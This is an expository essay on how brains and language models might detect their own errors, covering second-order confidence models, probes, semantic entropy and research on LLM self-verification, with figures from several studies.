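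When ρ = 0.5, the odds equal 1 at x = −0.601, where exp(2x) is 0.301, the evidence from the action is 0.591/0.178 = 3.33, and their product is 1. The system now needs less contrary evidence, because its action adds less to what the confidence signal already shows. But the noise that pushed the decision signal to the wrong side also tends to push the confidence signal the same way, so the confidence signal's average on errors rises from −1 to −0.24. When the dots are moving left, the system wrongly answers "right" on 15.87% of trials. Numerical integration shows that it makes this error with a confidence signal below −0.601 on 5.44% of leftward trials, so it detects 5.44/15.87 = 34.3% of its errors.

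When ρ = 1, the signals are identical, so every answer of "right" comes with a positive confidence signal and the system detects no errors. The calculation for answers of "left" is symmetrical.

| Correlation between the signals | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with confidence below one half | 57% | 34% | 0% |
| Right actions with confidence below one half | 3.3% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Accepted-answer accuracy, if the system rejects actions with confidence below one half | 92% | 89% | 84% |

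The generator's accuracy is 84% in every column, so correlation alone removes the whole benefit of checking. A system with identical signals could use a stricter threshold, rejecting answers with confidence below, say, 55.5%. It would then reject about 3.3% of its right answers, the same share as a system with independent signals, but catch only about 16% of its errors, compared with 57% for the system with independent signals.

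Error detection also depends on the quality of the confidence signal. With ρ = 0, raising the signal's standard deviation to 2 lowers the share of detected errors from 57% to 12%, while lowering it to 0.5 raises the share to 94%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the signal still catches about 92% of errors when ρ is 0.5. A good check that shares some of the generator's noise can therefore catch more errors than a poor independent one. In people, a confidence signal could be better than the decision signal if it includes information that arrived too late for the choice. Fleming and Daw report that people's confidence often separates their right and wrong answers better than a first-order model would allow.

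### Evidence for the second-order model

Unlike the first-order model, the second-order model predicts that people's own actions should affect their confidence. In the first-order model, a signal of zero gives 50% confidence. In the second-order model with independent signals, a confidence signal of zero gives 84%, because the calculation takes into account that the system's actions are usually right. Confidence judged after acting should therefore separate right from wrong answers better than confidence judged beforehand.

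Fleming and Daw found support for this in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Confidence ratings given after the decision distinguished right from wrong decisions better than ratings given before it. In another experiment, Fleming and colleagues applied magnetic stimulation to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Stimulation that conflicted with a person's response lowered confidence in correct choices without affecting accuracy.

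These results favour a role for action but don't establish the rest of the model. Fleming and Daw describe a rival, the stochastic detection and retrieval model, which also has two correlated signals but compares the confidence signal with fixed thresholds instead of calculating the probability that the action was right. It predicts that a higher correlation makes confidence more informative, so the benefit of independence depends on how the system uses its second signal. In *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) also dispute that people calculate confidence by Bayes' rule at all.

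*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a signal in Google's Gemma 3 27B that is partly independent of the model's token probabilities, although Gemma still endorsed 68% of its wrong answers.

### Noticing a slip without a second source of evidence

Fleming and Daw's model assumes that the action always follows the decision signal. *Part 2*, a web page that sets out a model for a planned experiment, argues that people can notice errors without independent information if this assumption is false. Suppose the evidence is 0.8, which favours "right", but noise in the movement makes the person press "left". The same evidence then gives the press only a 17% chance of being correct.

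This is a plausible account of slips under time pressure. A language model that samples its tokens can slip in a similar way when it happens to draw an unlikely one. But the alternative model still requires some separation, because it needs a record of the evidence without the noise that changed the action. Like an efference copy, it can't reveal a mistake in the evidence itself.

### What the model leaves out

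The calculations cover a single choice between two options. If "left" is wrong, "right" must be correct, but rejecting one title for a dissertation leaves countless others. Yeung and Summerfield add that most everyday actions unfold gradually, with no clear moment when the decision ends and its evaluation begins. Fleming and Daw also do not specify how the brain would carry out the calculation.

The system needs accurate estimates of how reliable its signals are and how closely they are related, but the model doesn't include a way for the system to learn them. If the correlation is really 0.5 but the system uses 0, it registers an error only when the confidence signal falls below −0.834, and it detects 25% of its errors instead of 34%. This happens because it treats its action and its confidence signal as separate evidence when they partly carry the same information. Fleming writes in a review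 that confidence in general depends on people's models of the world and of their own minds, which may be inaccurate.

The most important omission is an undetected bias that shifts both signals in the same direction. Suppose that, for some leftward stimuli, something adds 2 to both signals. Each then averages +1, exactly as if the dots were moving right, and the system wrongly answers "right" 84% of the time. Even with ρ = 0, its confidence falls below one half on only 3.3% of those errors. It correctly answers "left" on the other 16% of trials, but its confidence falls below one half on 57% of them. The monitor is therefore more likely to reject a correct answer than an incorrect one.

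The correlation ρ doesn't capture this problem, because it describes only the random variation around each signal's average. Over many repeats of the same stimulus, the two signals would have independent noise, but both would usually point to the wrong answer. A system could subtract a known bias, but this one can't be detected from the two signals alone. Some evidence suggests that human confidence has this weakness. *Part 1*, a companion page to *Part 2*, cites several experiments in which confidence reflected consistency with people's own response biases instead of purely objective accuracy.

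A learned falsehood similarly biases every attempt to recall the answer. Two language models that learned from the same text could share this bias, which is one way their errors could become correlated.

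## Error signals in a model's probabilities, activations and repeated answers

In a language model, the token probabilities that produce an answer serve as the decision signal. A monitor can reuse those probabilities or look for a second signal in the model's stated confidence, its answers when asked the same question again, or its internal activations.

### Computing the four signals

The simplest signal is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens,

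(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | question and earlier tokens),

where n is the number of tokens. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 it is −0.34, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.71 per token. This signal costs almost nothing, but many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities. It is a form of first-order confidence.

Any model that follows instructions can be asked to state its confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had models choose a description such as "Likely" or "Almost certain", each standing for a range of probabilities, and used the midpoint of that range as the confidence score. A related method is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to the token "True".

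Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures how much repeated answers disagree in meaning. A program samples several answers and groups those that mean the same, treating two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. In its simplest form,

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If a model names KRAS G12C as sotorasib's target in seven of ten samples and KRAS G12D in three, the entropy is 0.61. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai have an entropy of 1.10, and identical answers have an entropy of 0. Without the grouping, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as a disagreement. The main cost is that the model has to answer every question several times.

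A probe uses the activations, which are the numbers that each layer of the network computes at each token. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, every layer produces 5,376 of them per token. A linear probe gives each number a weight and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the list of activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The training examples need labels, and these determine what the probe learns to predict. Researchers usually label each answer right or wrong, but some use the model's own verdict on the answer, which can lead to a quite different probe.

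### Errors that repeat

The semantic entropy of a self-consistent error is zero, just as it is for the most secure right answers. Right answers that vary a little even look more doubtful than these errors, which explains why the AUROC can fall below 0.5. The other signals lose less, as Tan and colleagues found with trivia questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B:

| Monitor (AUROC) | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
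|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Trivia probe plus a probe on another model | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger model's remaining errors are therefore harder to detect on average. The exact numbers depend on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5. Some of the self-consistent errors would probably vary at a higher temperature.

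The last row of the table shows Tan and colleagues' proposed remedy, a cross-model probe. They give the question and the generator's answer to a second model, train another probe on that model's activations, and combine the two scores:

combined score = (1 − λ) × generator's probe + λ × second model's probe.

They choose λ, the weight of the second model, on separate data. The idea of using a second model came from observing that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This means that the second model could recognize many of the first one's errors. It doesn't establish that the two models' errors are independent, since unrelated models would rarely settle on the same wrong answer at all.

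The benefit could come from the second model's independence or from its greater knowledge. Tan and colleagues' tests on science questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B suggest that both matter. The generator's own probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each scored about 0.813 on their own. Adding Qwen2.5-3B to the generator's probe raised the score to 0.836, and adding Llama-3.2-3B, which comes from a different family, raised it to 0.845. Two equally good checks can therefore add different amounts, as the second-order model of confidence predicts, although a difference of about 0.01 on one set of questions is weak evidence.

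Greater knowledge had a larger effect. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 in combination. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best value of λ was 1, so the combined score did not use the generator's activations.

### Where stated confidence comes from

A model could work out its confidence only when someone asks for it, by looking back at the question and the answer. Or it could assess the answer as soon as it is complete and retrieve that assessment later. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these possibilities mainly in Gemma 3 27B, one of the company's models.

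They focused on the newline token directly after the answer. In this kind of model, a mechanism called attention lets each token draw only on earlier tokens, so activations at the newline can reflect the question and the answer, but not a later request for a confidence rating.

In one experiment, the researchers calculated the difference between Gemma's typical activations for high and low stated confidence. Adding this difference to the activations at the newline raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The effect was strongest in layers 21–25. At the colon just before the confidence rating, the same intervention worked best in layers 30–35, which is consistent with information moving from the newline to the colon.

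Another experiment replaced the newline activations for a question that Gemma had answered confidently with those from a question it had answered with low confidence. Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Swaps between questions with similar confidence changed stated confidence much less, so the newline activations seem to carry information about confidence, not just the content of the answer.

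Blocking attention gave more direct evidence about the route. Blocking the colon's attention to the question or answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition, while blocking its attention to the newline changed about 21%. Most ratings still stayed the same, so there must be other routes. Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval from the newline as the dominant mechanism but not the only one.

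They also tested whether stated confidence only reflects the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Activations at the newline explained 38% in one analysis and about 75% in another. Interventions at the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect on stated confidence.

Stated confidence therefore contains information that the token probabilities don't, but it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for average log-probability.

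### Gemma's verdicts on its own answers

A second paper from the same group, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tests whether the signal at the newline also supports error detection. Nathaniel Daw, who developed the second-order model with Fleming, is a co-author.

Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing the most probable token, and got 75.5% right. It was then given each question again with its own answer, judged whether that answer was correct, and answered a second time. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so about 82% of the accepted answers were right, a verifier gain of around 6 points. Of its second answers, 79.2% were right.

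Much of the problem is that Gemma answers "yes" too often. Its sensitivity, d', was 1.67, high enough for a much better filter. If the scores for right and wrong answers are equally spread, as d' assumes, a neutral threshold would accept about 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and about 92% of the accepted answers would be right.

Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that it hadn't produced. For 1,929 of the questions, GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers: one plausible, one clearly wrong and one from an unrelated subject.

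| Wrong answers on the 1,929 questions | Sensitivity (d') | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 1.78 | 59% |
| Planted, plausible | 2.57 | 31% |
| Planted, clearly wrong | 3.07 | 11% |
| Planted, unrelated | 5.08 | 2% |

The comparison doesn't isolate any bias Gemma may have in favour of its own answers. Gemma's own errors come only from questions it got wrong, whereas most of the planted errors come from questions it had answered correctly, and knowing the right answer makes a wrong one much easier to reject. The prompts also described the planted answers as "the candidate's", so the wording changed along with the answers.

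The researchers then trained a probe on the activations at the newline to predict Gemma's verdict. It had an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a combination of log-probability, stated confidence and whether the answer was right. On wrong answers alone, the probe had an AUROC of 0.958 and the combination 0.715. The activations came from before the instruction to check the answer, so Gemma's verdict was largely settled before it received that instruction.

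Predicting whether Gemma could correct an error was much harder. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Its stated confidence did not predict which ones (AUROC 0.52), and a probe on the newline did only a little better (0.61). The probe reached 0.81–0.86 on planted errors, but that task may have been easier because Gemma had already answered most of those questions correctly.

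### Restoring and removing the signal

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether Gemma used the signal at the newline, the researchers replaced the tokens of each answer with an average over other answers, in a sample of 1,000 questions. This reduced d', a measure of how well Gemma could tell right from wrong answers, from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring the newline at layer 30 raised d' to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the token after the newline had no effect, even though a probe could also predict the verdict from there.

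Replacing the newline activations with an average to remove their signal, however, had almost no effect on d' at any layer. Doing the same to the last token of the answer reduced d' to −0.21 at layer 22, though this also removes information about what the answer is. At layer 27, d' was 0.82 after averaging only the last answer token and 0.31 after averaging both positions. The newline can therefore carry most of the information used for Gemma's verdict, but removing it has little effect because the last answer token carries much of the same information.

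Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results on 3,500 questions. It accepted 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, with a d' of 1.63. A newline probe predicted its verdicts with an AUROC of 0.961. Restoring the newline recovered about 70% of the lost sensitivity, but as before, removing only the newline made little difference.

### Is this second-order confidence?

The researchers conclude that language models spontaneously develop a second-order confidence architecture. The best evidence is that Gemma's stated confidence predicted which of its wrong answers it would flag, with an AUROC of 0.70–0.74, while log-probability was close to useless for this. If Gemma had only been flagging its least probable answers, log-probability would have predicted the flags well.

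Their explanation is that producing an answer is like recall, while judging a finished answer is like recognition. People sometimes can't remember a name but know that a suggested one is wrong. Both processes would use the same stored knowledge, so a model that had learned a falsehood might recall it and then judge it correct.

The probe's high scores measure how well it predicts Gemma's verdict, which is wrong for most of Gemma's errors. Across all answers, the probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Stated confidence identified right answers no better than log-probability, a first-order signal, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.76.

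A second signal that is no better than the first can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two signals each have an AUROC of 0.75, and their correlation is 0.2 both among right answers and among wrong ones. If both have bell-shaped distributions, combining them gives an AUROC of about 0.81. Gemma's second signal may improve error detection by roughly this much in practice.

The researchers also argue that a first-order system has no basis for detecting an error, because it has already chosen the answer it considers most probable. But such a system can still reject answers that fall below a threshold, and choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't guarantee the most probable answer, since several wordings of another answer can have more probability between them. (Most of Gemma's answers were only one to three tokens long, so this was probably a minor factor.)

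The pattern was less clear outside Gemma's trivia answers. In Qwen, log-probability predicted the verdict better than stated confidence did (0.75 against 0.70), but stated confidence did better among wrong answers alone. The researchers also tested Gemma on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Among the items it would reconsider, d' was only 0.53, and Gemma was more confident in the wrong answers it accepted than in the right ones.

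These results suggest that both language models have a separate evaluation process, which is part of what the second-order model requires. They don't show that the process assesses truth accurately, or that it combines evidence as Fleming and Daw's equations describe.

### Truth or ease of recall

Probes trained on correctness might seem to avoid this problem, since their labels come from the facts rather than the model's verdict. According to *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell found in 2023 that classifiers trained on activations could distinguish true from false statements with 60–80% accuracy, including on new topics. Hadas Orgad and colleagues later reported that a model can encode the right answer while repeatedly giving a wrong one. These results could be taken to mean that probes detect something close to truth, or at least the model's knowledge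 of it.

The opposing view is that probes detect whether the model is recalling something. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". But if it says that Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu, was born in Chicago, it is using a strong association that it learned.

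To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked attention to the subject, such as a person's name, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers. With Llama-3-8B, a probe on the final token distinguished unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. Answer probability had AUROCs of 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones. After training to decline questions, the model refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

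Associated errors made up 16% of all errors in the test, but about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects, so they may be more common in everyday use than in the test.

The way Cheang and colleagues selected these errors explains part of the result. They chose errors in which the model's processing resembled its processing of right answers, so it is less surprising that probes on that processing confused the two. They acknowledge this effect of selection for attention, but found the same resemblance when they disrupted other parts of the network. Two of their three probes also used only information from before the answer, so they could not detect how well the finished answer fitted the question. Tan and colleagues selected self-consistent errors by behaviour alone. Probes detected these more easily than Cheang and colleagues' errors, but less easily than errors that varied between repeated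 answers.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, argues that probes trained on correctness may really read the model's opinion of its answer. The two usually agree, so an ordinary test can't tell them apart. In simplified form, suppose that an answer's activations are

o × u + s × v,

where o is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and s is +1 if the model accepts the answer and −1 if it rejects it. The directions u and v represent correctness and the model's judgement. Subtracting the average for wrong, rejected answers from the average for right, accepted ones gives the direction 2(u + v). A right answer that the model rejects has activations u − v, so its score along this direction is

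2(u + v)·(u − v) = 2(|u|² − |v|²).

A wrong answer that the model accepts gets the same score with the opposite sign, so the right answer scores higher only if the correctness component is larger than the judgement component.

Lu looked for such conflicts in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using maths problems and questions about film actors. Lu derived a direction using only right and wrong labels in one subject, then tested it on the other. In all eight comparisons, it tended to rank wrong answers the model had accepted above right answers it had rejected (AUROC 0.57–0.87). Lu then estimated separate directions for the model's judgement and for correctness. The judgement direction predicted the model's judgement in the other subject (0.57–0.93), but the correctness direction did worse than chance at predicting correctness (0.17–0.44).

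This is a strong reason not to assume that a probe detects truth just because it works on a new subject. But Lu deliberately studied cases in which the model was confident and its judgement conflicted with the facts, so we can infer little from them about how often a probe would fail in ordinary use. The directions were also simple differences between averages, and a classifier trained for a particular task might do better.

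*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's activations contain information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack. The researchers trained probes on three models' activations, taken after the models read a question but before any answer, to predict whether a particular model would answer correctly. On the full test sets, another model's activations often predicted this as well as the model's own. One reason is that the models were right and wrong on the same questions 75–80% of the time, so a probe could do well by detecting questions that are hard for all of them.

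Ashuach and colleagues got a different result when they considered only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its errors better than the other model's activations did in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. On mathematics questions, a model's own activations had no advantage. Ashuach and colleagues think the advantage on factual questions arises because each model retrieves its own memories, which also fits the view that probes detect recall.

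There is some evidence that the signal is not just ease of recall. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* compares the verdict probe's weights with those of a probe that predicts how often Gemma gets a question right in 20 attempts. The two sets of weights were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.007 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). This is weak evidence, because probes with dissimilar weights can still predict the same thing. A verdict probe trained on the sentence task predicted verdicts on trivia with an AUROC of 0.934, although its similarity to the trivia probe was only 0.13.

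The two views may each describe part of what happens. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that when a model has the relevant knowledge, the signal depends mainly on information flowing from the question to the answer. When the model lacks that knowledge, the signal depends more on patterns in the answer itself. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a probe with only two categories, true and false, cannot represent statements the model knows nothing about, and proposes a probe with a third category for them.

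For error detection, the dispute matters most when the model easily recalls something false. Results on Cheang and colleagues' associated errors and Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors suggest that probes still provide some information in these cases, but much less than they provide about guesses.

### Introspection

If a model had privileged access to its own workings, it might be able to report doubts that an outside observer could not infer. *Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that do not follow from the training data alone. In its experiments, models learned to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations more accurately than other models could after training on that same behaviour. They did poorly when the behaviour involved long outputs, such as stories, and the training did not carry over well to related tasks.

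Later studies disagree about how general this ability is. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) uses tests designed to separate self-knowledge from inferences an outsider could make. It concludes that frontier models have privileged access to how they will behave, but that success on one task or with one model doesn't readily carry over to another.

Others are more sceptical. Song, Hu and Mahowald found in 2025 that models' reports did not always match their own knowledge of language. According to Lu, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) shows that surface cues can produce performance that looks introspective. For example, a model that says it is unsure about an obscure person might only have learned that questions about obscure people are difficult. Kumaran and colleagues consider their results consistent with a 2025 Anthropic report that found some introspective awareness in language models, but they leave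 open whether retrieving a confidence signal counts as introspection in a stronger sense.

Even perfect introspection would not reveal a learned falsehood, because a model can report its confidence in a false answer quite accurately.

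## Asking the same model to check its answer

The most direct way to have a model detect its own errors is to ask it to check its answer. This method, called self-verification, needs no second model and no access to activations, so anyone who can prompt the model can use it. Developers often return the verdict to the model so that it can revise its answer.

### Four versions of the procedure

A model can check its answer in the same conversation, where the context contains the question, its reasoning and its answer, followed by an instruction to look for problems. Alternatively, a program can open a new conversation that contains only the question and the proposed answer. This leaves out the earlier reasoning and any indication that the answer is the model's own.

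Another version also hides the proposed answer from the model. The model solves the question again, and a program accepts the original answer if the new one matches it. Finally, the model can write several answers and try to select the best one. Researchers usually compare this with a majority vote among the answers, which doesn't require the model to evaluate them.

### Early hopes

Self-verification is attractive because checking an answer often takes less work than finding it. Solving an equation may take many steps, for example, while checking a solution takes one substitution. According to *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, the widespread belief that language models can critique and improve their own work seems to rest on this argument. The argument is much weaker if models mostly retrieve answers instead of computing them.

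In early tests, a method called RCI improved accuracy by about 7% on grade-school maths problems and about 15% on common-sense questions. But Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that RCI and a similar method, Reflexion, relied on the correct answers. A program compared each of the model's answers with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. On a multiple-choice test, guessing at random among the remaining options would also raise the score under this rule.

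Huang and colleagues repeated the tests without this help. The model answered, reviewed its answer and then answered again, up to two times.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | When correct answers decide when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
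| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

A little arithmetic shows why strong models have so much to lose. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, h the share of right answers that the review spoils and r the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then

accuracy after review = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r.

Suppose a model's accuracy is a before it checks its answers, and that checking corrects a fraction r of its wrong answers but makes a fraction h of its right answers wrong. Checking raises accuracy only if r/h is greater than a/(1 − a). For GPT-4 on maths, a is 0.955, so a/(1 − a) is about 21. Even if GPT-4 corrected half of its wrong answers, it would gain nothing if it also made 2.4% of its right answers wrong.

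The wording of the review prompt affected accuracy, especially for weaker models. Llama-2's accuracy on maths fell from 62% to 43.5% after one review with the standard prompt, but only to 58% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. But none of the prompts that Huang and colleagues tried improved accuracy.

They also found problems with two other methods. Self-Refine, which has a model give itself feedback, had raised scores on a constrained writing task from 44% to 67%, but the original instructions left out information that the feedback prompt contained. With clearer instructions, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticize one another's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on maths with nine responses in total, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine independent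 answers.

### What reasoning models changed

These results come from 2023 models. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write out their reasoning at length before giving a final answer, and these models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" and change course. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) investigated why other models rarely do this.

Tsui planted the same error in one of two places, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest example, either the user or the model states that 1 + 1 is 3. If the model corrects this only when the user appears to have written it, the problem can't be a lack of knowledge. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

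1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but 28% of the time when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65%.

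The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. A negative blind spot means that a model corrected errors in its own replies more often than errors in the user's message.

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, about the same as that of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. The models therefore already had the ability to correct these errors. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found that models without training in long reasoning could recover from planted errors (*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*). They suggest that reasoning training amplifies an existing ability.

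Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples that rarely show anyone making a mistake and correcting it. The models' activations also seem to have a direction that represents whose turn it is. Shifting two models' activations along this direction, towards the pattern for a user's message, made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it probably works in another way.

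Planted errors are useful for isolating the effect of the speaker's role, but a model's natural errors are harder for it to catch. When Tsui presented models' natural errors as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models could recognize the errors they corrected but had missed them before. The rest may reflect gaps in knowledge, which changing the speaker's role can't fix.

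*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to generate better answers did not make it correspondingly better at verifying its own answers, even on the same task.

### Choosing among several attempts

Recent models still have trouble selecting their best answer. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested GPT-5.4-mini on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose whole-number answers are easy to mark exactly. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem and chose one. At least one of the eight was right for 54.7% of the problems, but the chosen solution was right for only 41.9%. On 11 problems, the model chose a wrong solution when it had also written a right one.

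Jain calculates that GPT-5.4-mini's choices recovered 36% of the possible improvement. If the baseline is the accuracy of a single attempt, it must have been about 35%, and selection added about 7 points, while a perfect judge would have added 20. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Majority voting did not solve the problem, since the right answer to a hard question may appear only once or twice among eight attempts.

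Jain argues that the gap widens as models become more capable, because the stronger of the two generators had the larger gap in percentage points. Two models and 86 problems are weak evidence for a trend. Some widening would also be unsurprising if stronger models have more problems that they answer correctly only occasionally.

### Self-verification with medical images

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how models verify their own answers. They gave six models questions about medical images from five datasets. The questions included which organ an image shows, where an abnormality is, how many abnormalities there are and what disease they indicate. After answering, each model received the image, the question and its answer in a new conversation, and judged whether the answer was correct.

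On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. They also accepted about 81% of their right ones, calculated from the balanced accuracy that Jin and colleagues report (the average of the shares of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected). These rates give a sensitivity, d', of only 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 1.67 for Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The models in the medical study could barely tell their right answers from their wrong ones, so a stricter threshold would mostly have rejected more of both.

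Jin and colleagues tested whether the models were especially lenient towards their own errors. They had all six judge every model's wrong answers without telling them which model had written each one. The 122,364 judgements let them separate how lenient each verifier was in general, how convincing each generator's errors were, and any additional effect when the verifier and generator were the same model.

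All six models showed this additional effect. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the model's own. Odds are the probability of accepting divided by the probability of rejecting, so the probabilities rise less. For example, if a model accepts 60% of other models' errors, it would accept 78% of its own comparable errors at an odds ratio of 2.3, and 93% at an odds ratio of 8.5.

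Repeated checking also left most errors uncorrected. In another experiment, the generator received the verifier's verdict and explanation and answered again, for up to five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67–96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, with the verifier's approval. The process corrected only 1.5–5.9% of them, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The prompt may have contributed to this decline by encouraging models to change right answers, since it asked for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict.

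The study covers only medical images and small open models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, so its percentages can't be applied to the leading commercial models. Medical images also seem unusually difficult. In a smaller comparison, false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images.

### Three explanations

A model could favour its own errors because it prefers its own writing style, because seeing a proposed answer makes that answer seem more plausible (anchoring), or because it repeats the mistake when it checks. Rewriting the answer in another style should reduce the effect of style, and hiding the answer should prevent anchoring, but neither will help a model that misreads the image the same way every time.

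Style has received the most attention. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models could recognize their own writing and tended to favour it, and that models that were better at recognizing it showed more bias. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early tests did not separate bias from quality. A strong model that always prefers its own summaries to a much weaker model's may be judging correctly.

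Other work suggests that models prefer familiar or machine-written text in general, rather than their own in particular. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes research by Wataoka and colleagues in which the bias persisted when a different model was the judge, so "familiarity bias" may be a better name. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable preference for a model's own output, only a shared preference among models for machine-written text. Style is also less likely to affect judgments in the medical study, because the prompt asked for concise answers, and a phrase such as "left lung" reveals little about its author.

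Jin and colleagues tested whether models generally prefer their own answers, using 1,200 answers, half of them right. Models accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, by about 10 percentage points when the answers were right and 18 when they were wrong. Because the gap was larger for wrong answers, Jin and colleagues conclude that a general preference for a model's own output can't fully explain the leniency towards errors. The evidence is mixed, since this difference came largely from Gemma-4, and three of the six models showed almost no difference or the reverse.

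The greater acceptance of right answers may also come from the model silently solving the question again, rather than from a preference. A model that does this will tend to agree with its own earlier answer, right or wrong, and will agree less often with another model's.

The evidence for anchoring is clearer, at least in one model. Phi-4 had accepted the proposed answers to 68 yes/no questions. When Jin and colleagues then proposed the opposite answers, it accepted 63 of those too. This could be anchoring or a habit of agreeing, but either would help explain why the models also accepted many errors that other models had made.

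But removing the anchor did not solve the problem. When models answered 1,503 of the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79.0% of the new answers matched or were compatible with the old error. In a separate marking, only 8.3% of the new answers were right. This favours the third explanation for the models' own errors, that the check repeats the mistake. In the second-order model's terms, a new conversation removes the record of the first decision but leaves most of the shared noise and bias.

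### Testing one visible difference

Giving the models a better view of the evidence did not reliably help either. For some images, Jin and colleagues marked the region that contained the answer or cropped the image to it. The models then accepted fewer answers but got no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

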